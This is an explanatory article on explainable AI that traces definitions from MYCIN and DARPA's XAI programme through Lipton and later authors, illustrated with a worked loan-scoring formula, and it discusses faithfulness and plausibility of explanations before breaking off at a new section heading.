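# Explainable AI: its founding definitions, its methods, and what explanations do for trust, safety and accountability

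## Background: opaque models, two kinds of requirement, and a loan example

Explainable AI, or XAI, aims to build AI systems whose workings or decisions people can understand. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme of the same name. The field exists because many AI systems reach their outputs through computations that nobody, not even their developers, can follow in useful detail. That becomes a practical problem when a system turns down a loan application or flags a medical scan and somebody asks why.

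In machine learning, a *model* is a computation that turns an input into an output. The input is a set of *features*, the separate facts that the computation uses, such as floor area and postcode for a model of house prices, or the colour values of the pixels for an image model. The output is called a *prediction* even when nothing is being forecast, as when a model labels a photograph "cat".

The model's *parameters* are numbers that determine how its output depends on the features, and they are set by training. A developer supplies past cases with known answers. A program measures how far the model's predictions are from those answers, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this, often millions of times. A trained model is the computation with the parameter values it had when training stopped.

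### The lender's formula

Take a lender that scores applicants on three yes-or-no features: a steady job (a), high debt (b) and a recent missed payment (c). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a developer trained a model on the lender's past loans and got this:

score = 60 + 20a − 10b − 10c − 30bc

The lender approves a loan at a score of 50 or more. The example is invented and much smaller than a real credit model, but the setting is ordinary. *Explainability as a non-functional requirement* (Chazette and Schneider, 2020) mentions, among the everyday uses of such systems, software that helps a bank manager judge whether a customer is suitable for a loan.

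The model has five parameters, and anyone who sees them can tell what each one does. Every applicant starts at 60. A steady job adds 20, while high debt and a missed payment each subtract 10. The last term subtracts another 30 from applicants with both problems, since the product of b and c is 0 unless both are 1.

One applicant has a steady job, high debt and a recent missed payment, so a = b = c = 1. The score is 60 + 20 − 10 − 10 − 30 = 30, and the lender refuses. With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible applicants, so the whole behaviour of the model fits in a small table:

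| Steady job (a) | High debt (b) | Missed payment (c) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | refuse |

The lender refuses exactly those applicants who have both high debt and a missed payment. A steady job always raises the score by 20 but never changes the decision. Even with the formula, this takes a minute to work out.

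The applicant and the loan officer don't have the formula, so they can see the score and the decision but not how the model reaches them. For them the model is a *black box*, which means that people can observe its outputs but can't follow how it produces them. It is not a black box for the developer, who can see the formula. The obstacle here is secrecy, and the lender could remove it by giving the applicant and the officer the formula on one sheet of paper.

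### Why nobody can read a neural network this way

Publishing the parameters of a neural network would not help much. A neural network is a model made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the total (a common one turns negative totals into zero) and passes the outcome on. The last layer gives the prediction. The developer can print every parameter and redo any of the multiplications by hand.

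The developer doesn't know what the numbers mean. In the lender's formula, the −10 is attached to "high debt", which everybody understands. In a large network, most parameters multiply the output of another neuron, and that output has no label explaining what it represents. A parameter of −0.37 between two neurons deep in the network is uninformative until somebody knows what both neurons do, which depends on thousands of other parameters.

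A model's parts have no labels because nobody designed them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, and that training produces the mechanisms. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Generative AI systems, which produce text or images, are "grown more than they are built", and a person who looks inside one finds billions of numbers.

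For years, many researchers doubted that they could label each neuron by finding out what it responds to, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing until they combine with others.

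Cammarata challenged that picture in late 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argued that researchers had misread the evidence, and estimated that in one language model about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job. On this account, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then reported measurements on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given a short description of a neuron, a second AI model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though some neurons had several unrelated jobs.

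Other researchers are unpersuaded. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Bigger models also give people more to read, even if every neuron is legible. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its predictions almost the same, and found that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

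Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, it does not follow that developers can read a network's reasons off its parameters. Tigges and colleagues got their descriptions by having AI agents run experiments on the neurons, not by inspecting the parameters. The reason for one output is also unlikely to be found in one place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

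Two large laboratories have scaled back their interpretability goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar move at Anthropic, away from trying to fully understand how networks work. For now, a large neural network remains a black box even to the people who trained it.

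### Functional and non-functional requirements

How much that matters depends on what people require of the system. Engineers usually sort requirements into two kinds. The first is the *functional requirement*. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) says it concerns a result or behaviour that one of the system's functions must provide. For example, the lender's system must take in three answers, compute a score and return "approve" or "refuse".

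A *non-functional requirement* concerns the qualities of the system or the constraints on it. Privacy is one such quality. An applicant's payment record should not reach people who have no legitimate reason to see it, and a scoring system that correctly computes 30 but displays it to everybody in the branch meets its functional requirement while violating the applicant's privacy. Usability is another quality, which for the lender means that a loan officer can enter the answers without mistakes while serving a customer. Safety is also a quality, though it matters more for a car's brakes than for a credit score. Glinz defines it in terms of an acceptable probability that the system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A law that forbids lenders to consider an applicant's religion would be a constraint.

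Whether a requirement is functional or non-functional can depend on how it is worded. Glinz's 2007 paper *On Non-Functional Requirements* words one need, the security of customer data, in three ways. "Prevent any unauthorized access" is a non-functional requirement under all the definitions the paper surveys, and so is a version that caps the probability of a successful intrusion at one in 100,000. But a rule that the database shall admit only users it has authorised by name and password is functional because it describes a behaviour, even though the underlying need is the same.

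With machine learning, a team must also decide what a non-functional requirement applies to. Habibullah and Horkoff (2021), in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, interviewed ten engineering practitioners and observed that a team may set such requirements on the model, the data or the whole system. The lender might have a reasonable formula but unreasonable records, for instance if some branches log missed payments more strictly than others. A review of the research literature, *Classification, Challenges, and Automated Approaches to Handle Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems* (2023), identified 30 such qualities, and Chazette and Schneider treat explainability as a non-functional requirement in its own right.

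### Verification and the need for a specification

*Verification* means showing that a system meets a stated specification, which is a systematic description of the properties the system should have. The specification has to be written down or otherwise fixed, because otherwise two people can check the same system against different ideas of what those properties are.

Suppose the lender had told its programmers only that applicants need a score of "about 50", and one of them coded this as "more than 50". Applicants without a steady job who have either high debt or a missed payment, but not both, score exactly 50. The program would refuse them loans, and nobody could say whether it was wrong. If the rule is "50 or more", a tester can run all eight cases and compare the results with the table.

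Such a check shows whether the system follows the rule, but not whether the rule is a good one. Engineers use a separate term, *validation*, for confirming that a system meets the needs of the people it affects. A lender could verify that its software applies a formula correctly even if the formula treats some customers badly.

Larger systems are harder to verify, partly because nobody can test every possible photograph or sentence. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover all inputs, but it needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has one for many of the qualities people care about, such as treating applicants fairly. Glinz points out that a purely qualitative requirement can't be verified directly, so people have to judge the system in use, try out a prototype, or break the requirement down into something they can check. There is broad agreement on what to measure for speed or data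 volume, but for most other qualities the people involved must first agree on a measure.

### What people might want explained

An *explanation* is information that helps a given person understand some aspect of a system. In the loan case, at least four people might each ask for a different explanation.

The applicant knows three facts and that the lender refused the loan, but not which facts counted against the application or what would have to change before the next one. The applicant may also suspect a mistake, since a missed payment on file can be a clerical error. Nobody can tell from one case whether the lender would have refused anyone else in the same position.

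The loan officer has to give the applicant an explanation and wants it to be true. If the lender lets staff refer doubtful refusals to a manager, the officer also needs to know whether the score is likely to be wrong in this case.

The developer can answer "Why 30?" by doing the sum, but still has questions about where the parameters came from. Do people with high debt and a missed payment really default so much more often that the combination deserves an extra −30, or did the past records contain only a dozen such people? Will the formula still work after a recession?

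A regulator is more interested in applicants as a whole than in this one. It asks whether having a steady job is a proxy for something the lender may not consider, such as age or disability, whether the lender can justify its rule, and who is accountable when the rule does harm. In some kinds of lending, these questions have legal force. Amodei cites mortgage assessment as a case where the law requires explainable decisions, which prevents lenders from adopting models they cannot see inside.

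Chazette and Schneider observe that when a system is opaque, people find it hard to tell which factors it took into account and whether its decisions are fair. The lender could reveal the factors by publishing the formula. The applicant would then know exactly where the 30 came from, but might still think the refusal unfair. The developer, who already had the formula, would learn nothing new about the next recession. This leaves open which of these needs an explanation can meet.

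## What the founding texts meant by explainable, interpretable and transparent

### Expert systems that printed their rules

In the 1970s some programs could already explain their advice, because people had written the reasoning into them as rules. These programs, called *expert systems*, applied rules collected from human experts. Stanford's MYCIN, one of the best known, questioned a doctor about a patient with an infection, worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended drugs. One of its rules was that if an organism is round and gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

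MYCIN's explanations started as a debugging aid. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that their colleague Shortliffe added a command to display the rule the program was working on, written in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that doctors could use the same display if it were in English. Davis later turned the command into two, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows both in use during a consultation.

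MYCIN's question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor can type WHY instead of answering. The program then prints its current goal, which is to find the organism's category, and three facts it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Finally, it prints the rule that needs the missing fact: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, the program prints the goal that the category serves, which is to identify the organism. HOW traces a fact back to its source. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is gram-negative, the answer is "You said so", with the number of the question.

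MYCIN can do this because it records each goal, the rules it tried for that goal and whether they succeeded. WHY moves up through this record and HOW moves down. Scott and colleagues write that an explanation "can simply entail printing each rule" in English. A lender with such a program could show the refused applicant that the missed payment took off 10 points, that the missed payment and high debt together took off another 30, and that the record of the missed payment came from a particular branch's files. The applicant would then know where to complain if the record was a clerical error.

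The rules are less helpful to somebody who doubts them or wants to learn from them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes finding this problem while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained only the rule, so it could report that it had applied the rule but could not explain the reason for it. It also had no medical reason for considering one hypothesis before another, because it tried rules in the order somebody had entered them.

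Clancey later also became more cautious about the background reasons for a rule. In the 1970s the team had thought of them as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey calls them a rationale composed after the fact, which helps later readers interpret why somebody wrote the rule and improve it.

### Simulated soldiers with a menu of questions

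The term "explainable artificial intelligence" comes from work on Full Spectrum Command, a game that trains US Army infantry captains. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) credits the term to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). In the game, a player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a town. The player draws up a plan with a task for each platoon, adjusts it by radio as the soldiers carry it out, and then reviews the mission.

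Several steps lie between an order and a soldier's movements. The program splits "clear the building" into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. It gives one squad the first task and the other squads the second, then splits the assault by floor and room. Separate code makes soldiers react to events, for instance by taking cover. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would feel their orders made no difference, or would blame the AI for failures their own orders had caused.

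During the mission, the game logs every shot, new unit and change of task with a time stamp, producing thousands or tens of thousands of records. In the review, the player can replay the mission, stop at any moment and click on a soldier. A menu offers five questions, about the platoon's mission, progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition. The program answers by looking up the platoon's state at that moment and filling in a sentence template. A typical answer is that the second platoon's mission is to clear a building in two steps, and that one squad is busy with the first while another waits.

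Van Lent and colleagues had the more ambitious ideal of giving the user "an easily understood chain of reasoning" from the order, through the program's knowledge and inference, to the resulting behaviour. Their system falls well short of it. A trainee can learn that a squad is securing the perimeter as part of clearing a building, but not why the perimeter has to come first, because the developers wrote down the sequence without the reason, as MYCIN's developers had done with tetracycline. Core and colleagues give the similar example of a soldier who throws a grenade before the team enters a room. Nobody can recover the purpose of that step from a program that contains only the step, so they argue for simulations that also store the goals, preconditions and effects of each action. Lane, Core and colleagues still call "why" questions a significant technological challenge in *Explainable Artificial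 Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, an account of the follow-up system.

The answers did reveal some of how the program worked, which the developers didn't always welcome. Early versions also let players ask about squads and smaller teams. Van Lent and colleagues removed these questions, partly to keep players' attention on platoons and partly because the explanations exposed behaviour that didn't match Army doctrine. There was no evidence yet that the remaining answers helped anyone learn. The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003 but did not mention the explanations in its results.

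### DARPA's definition by effect on users

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, cites both the MYCIN work and the Army game, and explains why their approach no longer sufficed. Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so a trace of their steps could be the basis for an explanation. But these systems were expensive to build and handled the complexity of the real world poorly. Machine learning systems did better by constructing their own internal representations, but they left no trace that people could read.

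The call's stated goal is to "enable end users to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new AI systems. An end user is someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. DARPA's examples are an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, and an operator testing an autonomous system before its use in missions. At the lender's branch, the end user would be the loan officer. The applicant has more at stake, but both of DARPA's examples are people who work with a system rather than those it makes decisions about.

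DARPA saw three research challenges: how to produce more explainable models, how to design interfaces that give users explanations, and what makes an explanation psychologically effective. Eleven teams worked on the models and interfaces, and a twelfth worked on the psychology. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, a page by Clancey, who had earlier worked on explaining MYCIN's rules and was now in the psychology group. The teams first chose their own problems and then worked on common ones, so that an independent government evaluator could compare the teams.

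DARPA suggested three strategies for the models, partly because it assumed the most accurate methods are often the least explainable and wanted options in between. In *deep explanation*, developers change a neural network's design or training so that it learns features people can understand, or train a second network to generate explanations. *Interpretable models* have more structure from the start, such as a list of if-then rules learned from data. In *model induction*, developers treat the model as a black box, try out inputs and infer a simpler, approximate model from the outputs.

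An outsider could do model induction on the lender. After submitting all eight possible applications, the outsider would work out that the lender refuses people who have both high debt and a missed payment. This rule predicts every decision correctly but contains none of the lender's five numbers, so the outsider would never discover that a steady job is worth 20 points.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand AI through effective explanations and was interested in the psychology of explaining. For Gunning and Aha, a summary of a system's inner workings is not enough, and evaluators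 have to measure how explanations affect users' satisfaction, their mental model (their idea of how the system works), their performance on a task, and whether they trust the system when they should.

Under this definition, you can't tell whether a system is explainable by inspecting the model alone. Whether the lender's formula passes might depend on how clearly the screen presents it. MYCIN's developers had listed persuasion among their reasons for wanting explanations, along with understanding, debugging, education and acceptance. But DARPA's definition requires users to trust a system "appropriately", so an explanation that persuades loan officers to accept wrong scores fails to meet it.

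### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

While DARPA was asking for explainable models, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton separated two ideas that the word had covered. *Transparency* concerns how a model works. A *post-hoc explanation* is information extracted from a trained model, and it can be useful without revealing how the model works.

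Lipton describes three ways a model can be transparent. The strictest is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but the lender's formula is simulatable however the word is interpreted.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The −10 for high debt seems to have one. Lipton warns that such explanations are fragile even in a *linear model*, which multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds up the results, because a parameter can depend on which other features are in the model. A model may associate vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, if the lender's developer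 dropped the term −30bc and fitted the rest of the formula as closely as possible to the same eight scores, the parameter for a missed payment would change from −10 to −25.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. With linear models, people can prove that training reaches a single best solution, even on data they haven't seen. They have no such proof for deep neural networks (networks with many layers) and can't guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem.

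Post-hoc explanations include sentences, pictures and comparisons with similar cases. For example, a program that classifies a tumour as malignant might point to other tumours that resemble it. Developers can provide such explanations without replacing an accurate but opaque model, but the explanations may be plausible and wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second put the first model's strategy into words. The second model was trained to imitate human players' explanations, so its sentences could sound right without describing how the first model chose its actions.

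### Two definitions for the whole field

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it "in understandable terms to a human". They use the word much as DARPA used "explainability", and concede that nobody has a formal definition of "explanation". They propose using tests to give the term meaning. Researchers can watch experts use explanations in real work or give lay people simpler tasks. They can also calculate a stand-in measure, such as how few features a model uses, once experiments with people have justified it.

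Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish *global* interpretability, which means knowing the patterns in general, from *local* interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for one decision, such as a rejected loan application. For the lender, "we refuse everybody with both high debt and a missed payment" is a global explanation, and "you had high debt and a missed payment" is a local one. Their definition of interpretability mentions only "a human", but they suspect that a user's expertise and available time change which explanations work. They also think that some systems don't need to be interpretable, and that the need comes from gaps in how people have specified a problem.

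Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define an explainable AI as one that, given an audience, produces "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". They start from a dictionary definition of "explanation" and add the audience because both the choice of details and their clarity depend on who is listening. For example, a statistician may find a linear model transparent, while other people may need a picture of it. They consider DARPA's wording incomplete because it mentions understanding and trust but omits other reasons people want explanations, such as fairness and the search for causes.

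Barredo Arrieta and colleagues separate interpretability from explainability. They define interpretability as a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to an observer, and equate it with transparency. They define explainability as an active characteristic that covers anything a model does to clarify its internal functions. They also adopt Lipton's three kinds of transparency but nest them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

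| Text | What is explained | To whom | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues, on MYCIN | The rules and facts the program used | Doctors, experts and developers | A complete and comprehensible answer from the program's own records |
| Van Lent and colleagues | A platoon's task and state; ideally, the path from order to behaviour | Army trainees and instructors | The user can follow how an order led to the behaviour |
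| DARPA | Single decisions, strengths and weaknesses, future behaviour | End users who depend on the system | Users understand the system, trust it appropriately and manage it effectively |
| Lipton, transparency | The whole model, its parts or its training | A person, not further specified | The model meets one stated form of transparency |
| Lipton, post-hoc explanation | Whatever useful information somebody can extract | Practitioners and end users | Evidence that the explanation achieves a stated objective |
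| Doshi-Velez and Kim | General patterns or one decision | A human | Good results in tests with people, or on a measure that such tests support |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | How the model functions | A stated audience | That audience finds it clear or easy to understand |

### Three hard cases

A *decision tree* is a chart of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. DARPA's call gives decision trees as an example of the most explainable methods. Suppose the lender's tree has 10,000 nodes, each a question or a final prediction. If every question has two answers and the tree is evenly balanced, a single applicant passes through only 12 or 13 questions, which an officer could read aloud. But nobody can keep all of the tree's roughly 5,000 final predictions in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two kinds, one that depends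 on the size of the whole model and one that depends on the computation needed for a single prediction. This tree is simulatable only in the second sense.

A small neural network can pass both. Four neurons and an output neuron are enough to reproduce the lender's formula. Three of the neurons pass on a, b and c unchanged. The fourth computes b + c − 1 and replaces negative totals with 0, so it gives 1 for applicants with both problems and 0 for everyone else. The output neuron multiplies the four results by 20, −10, −10 and −30 and adds 60, so anyone who can check the formula can also check the network.

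So Lipton is right that a model's type says little about whether people can understand it unless its size is also known. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues partly agree, since they count a network with a single neuron as simulatable but not a very long list of rules. The tree does have one advantage, because each of its questions can be in plain language, while the fourth neuron has an obvious meaning only because somebody designed it by hand. How much of the tree someone has to read also depends on what they want to know. The applicant may be content with 13 questions and answers, but a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats people in general would have to read all 5,000 endings.

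The second case is a linear model with unreadable features. Suppose the lender scores each applicant with a weighted sum of three numbers bought from another company, which derives them from hundreds of account records by a secret method. An officer can do the sum in a minute, so the model is simulatable, and its training can be understood. But it isn't decomposable, because nobody at the branch knows what the numbers mean. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily processed features to perform as well as neural networks, which can work with rawer data.

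Such a model doesn't fit the nested levels of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which don't allow a model to be simulatable but not decomposable. They could reply that doing a sum with meaningless inputs isn't really thinking the model through. That would save the scheme, but it would make their simulatability stricter than Lipton's. DARPA's test is simpler to apply, and the model fails it because the officer can recite the sum and still can't tell when to doubt it.

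The third case is an experienced loan officer who turns somebody down and explains that the applicant's debts were growing faster than their income. The officer can't describe the brain process that led to the refusal. Lipton points out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. Their explanations are post-hoc and can mislead. Lipton cites reports that admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim would presumably call the officer interpretable. In the vocabulary of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, the officer is explainable but not interpretable.

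Some experts can't even justify what they do. When Clancey and others on the MYCIN project asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Unlike the loan officer, who can defend the refusal but can't show what produced it, MYCIN could show exactly which rule had produced its advice but not why the rule was right.

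### Which disagreements are only about words

Doshi-Velez and Kim say "interpretability" where Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say "explainability", but the difference is only in wording. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues don't keep to their own distinction between the two terms. Shortly after calling interpretability passive, they define it as an ability to explain, in nearly the same words as Doshi-Velez and Kim. "Algorithmic transparency" can also mislead, because Lipton means that people understand the training procedure, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mean mainly that a user can understand how the model gets from input to output.

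It would be clearer to call a model *transparent* if people can understand it without a separate explanation, and to use *interpretability* for how well people can understand a model. A system would be *explainable* if someone could explain it to a stated audience in a stated context. The lender's formula is transparent to its developer. A large neural network might be explainable to a loan officer for a particular purpose without being transparent to anyone.

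A system can be transparent in Lipton's sense and still fail DARPA's goal, or meet the goal without being transparent, so better vocabulary would not reconcile the two. Suppose the lender posts its formula in every branch and the officers misread it. The model is still transparent, but DARPA's programme would count it as a failure. Conversely, a few well-chosen past cases might help officers spot bad scores from a model that remains opaque. Researchers can assess transparency by examining the model and its training, but they need experiments with users to tell whether a system meets DARPA's goal.

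Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation must be *faithful*, that is, accurate about what produced the output. MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the program printed the rules it had just applied. DARPA was open to looser explanations. Under model induction, its call suggests that programs might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, which is close to what Lipton warns against. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first associate explainability with an accurate and comprehensible stand-in for the decision maker, but their final definition omits accuracy. Read literally, that definition would accept a false explanation that was easy to understand. For example, the lender might tell the refused applicant that the problem was the lack of a steady job, even though a steady job never changes the lender's decision. An applicant without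 one would easily understand this and might spend a year looking for work.

The last dispute is over whether explaining a decision includes justifying it. Clancey thought a teaching program had to supply the reasons behind its rules, and van Lent and colleagues called the lack of such reasons their system's fundamental limitation. Lipton's three kinds of transparency don't require such reasons, so the lender's formula can satisfy all three even if nobody can defend the extra −30 for applicants with both problems. The developer has to check the loan records to find out whether those applicants default more often.

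## What makes an explanation good, and how that is tested

### How people explain things to each other

DARPA wanted to know what makes an explanation psychologically effective, a question psychologists and philosophers had studied for decades. Most AI researchers seemed to rely on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, so Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications by psychologists and philosophers. The survey's four main findings are all about everyday explanations of particular events.

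People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls the event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. People often leave the foil unspoken, although the right answer depends on it. Suppose an applicant with high debt and a missed payment asks why they were refused a loan. If they are thinking of a neighbour who got a loan with similar debts but no missed payments, the answer is the missed payment. If they are thinking of a colleague who got a loan after missing a payment but has few debts, the answer is the debt. Neither answer needs to list every cause of the refusal.

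*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn from explanations that contrast an AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. In an online experiment with 628 participants, an AI gave advice on which exercise to recommend. One group saw the reasons for the AI's choice. Another saw how it differed from the choice that a second model expected a person to make. The second group became better at making these decisions on their own, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. The experiment covered only short-term learning, and it found only weak evidence that a contrast with a well-predicted human choice works better than a contrast with a random one.

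People also select only a few of an event's causes when they explain it. Miller cites a story about a fatal car accident that is a few paragraphs long but involves over 20 events and 30 causes, of which people mention very few. They favour causes that are abnormal or intentional. The 1986 Challenger explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem a better explanation because there is oxygen at every launch. In the loan case, the 60 points that everyone starts with are like the oxygen, which leaves the debt and the missed payment as possible explanations. If most applicants have debts, an officer who wanted to name one cause would probably choose the missed payment.

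The formula doesn't support that choice, since removing either problem would raise the score from 30 to 70. Miller describes a measure by Chockler and Halpern that assigns a cause a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is roughly the number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Here N is 0 for both problems, so each has the maximum responsibility of 1. An officer who mentions only the missed payment is adding a judgement about what is normal that isn't in the model.

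Miller's third finding is that causes satisfy people more than probabilities do. A student who asks why they got only 50% in an exam doesn't want to hear that most students got about 50%. Likewise, the applicant would learn little from the share of applications that the lender refuses, and more from hearing that the two problems together took an extra 30 points off the score. But if the applicant asks why the deduction is so large, the lender may have only a statistic to offer, such as a high default rate among past borrowers with both problems. According to Miller, a generalisation like this is unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause of its own, which the lender would have to look for outside the model.

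Finally, people explain things in conversation, and they expect an explainer, like any speaker, to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say no more than necessary. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues that Miller describes, participants read a police report about a school fight and explained the assault to someone who already knew part of the story. They tended to pick causes they thought the listener didn't know. The applicant knows about the debts but may not know about the missed payment on file, so the officer should mention it. Irrelevant details can do harm. In other experiments, people who knew how many hours a student studied made less extreme predictions of the student's grades when researchers added irrelevant facts. A refusal letter that discusses the applicant's steady job might similarly distract from the two facts that mattered.

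These findings describe what people want from an explanation, but an explanation can satisfy all those wants and still be false. Miller accepts that a convincing explanation could sometimes be better than the true cause if the goal is to create trust. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) consider it "fundamentally unethical" to increase trust with a simplified description whose limitations users can't understand. Gilpin and colleagues are more persuasive in the case of the loan, because an applicant who believes a false explanation may waste months acting on it or leave a clerical error unchallenged.

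### Faithfulness, plausibility and understanding

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Researchers often conflate the two. Understanding differs from both because it changes what a person can do. For example, they may now be able to predict the model's next decision or notice a mistake.

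Lipton's example of a model trained to imitate human explanations shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If the lender trained such a model on its officers' old refusal letters, the new letters might list debts growing faster than income as the reason for a refusal, although income isn't in the formula. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge relies on it to interpret a prediction that somebody will reoffend.

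Plausible explanations can also make people feel they understand a model. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a striking picture can do this whether or not it represents the model correctly. They cite two early experiments in which people saw images with the parts a network had supposedly used highlighted. The highlighting didn't help people predict the network's answers in one experiment and helped only a little in the other.

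Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more *complete* the more situations it lets people anticipate. They point out that a full list of a network's parameters, or weights, and operations is perfectly complete, but such a list is useless to almost everyone. ResNet, a popular image classifier, performs about 10 billion operations per image, so a person doing one per second would need more than 300 years to follow a single prediction. Because complete explanations tend to be hard to understand and simple ones tend to help people predict little, Gilpin and colleagues want systems to offer several levels of detail.

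The severity of this conflict depends on what people want to predict. The one-sentence rule that the lender refuses everyone with both problems completely explains its decisions, but not its scores. An explanation can also be faithful without being complete. For example, the statement that having both problems lowers the applicant's score by an extra 30 points is true, even though it leaves out most of the formula.

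People's accounts of their own choices can be sincere and still unfaithful. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them mentioned position when they gave their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. A shop manager who believed those reasons would fail to predict how shoppers would choose if the stockings were rearranged.

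Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems right, because people who knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting would not show how the system reached its answers.

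A common alternative is to check whether the explanation leads to the same outputs as the model. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumes two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. The loan example contradicts that assumption, because the one-sentence rule gives the same decisions as the formula without computing a score. Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never exist for complex models, and call for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

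### Three kinds of evaluation

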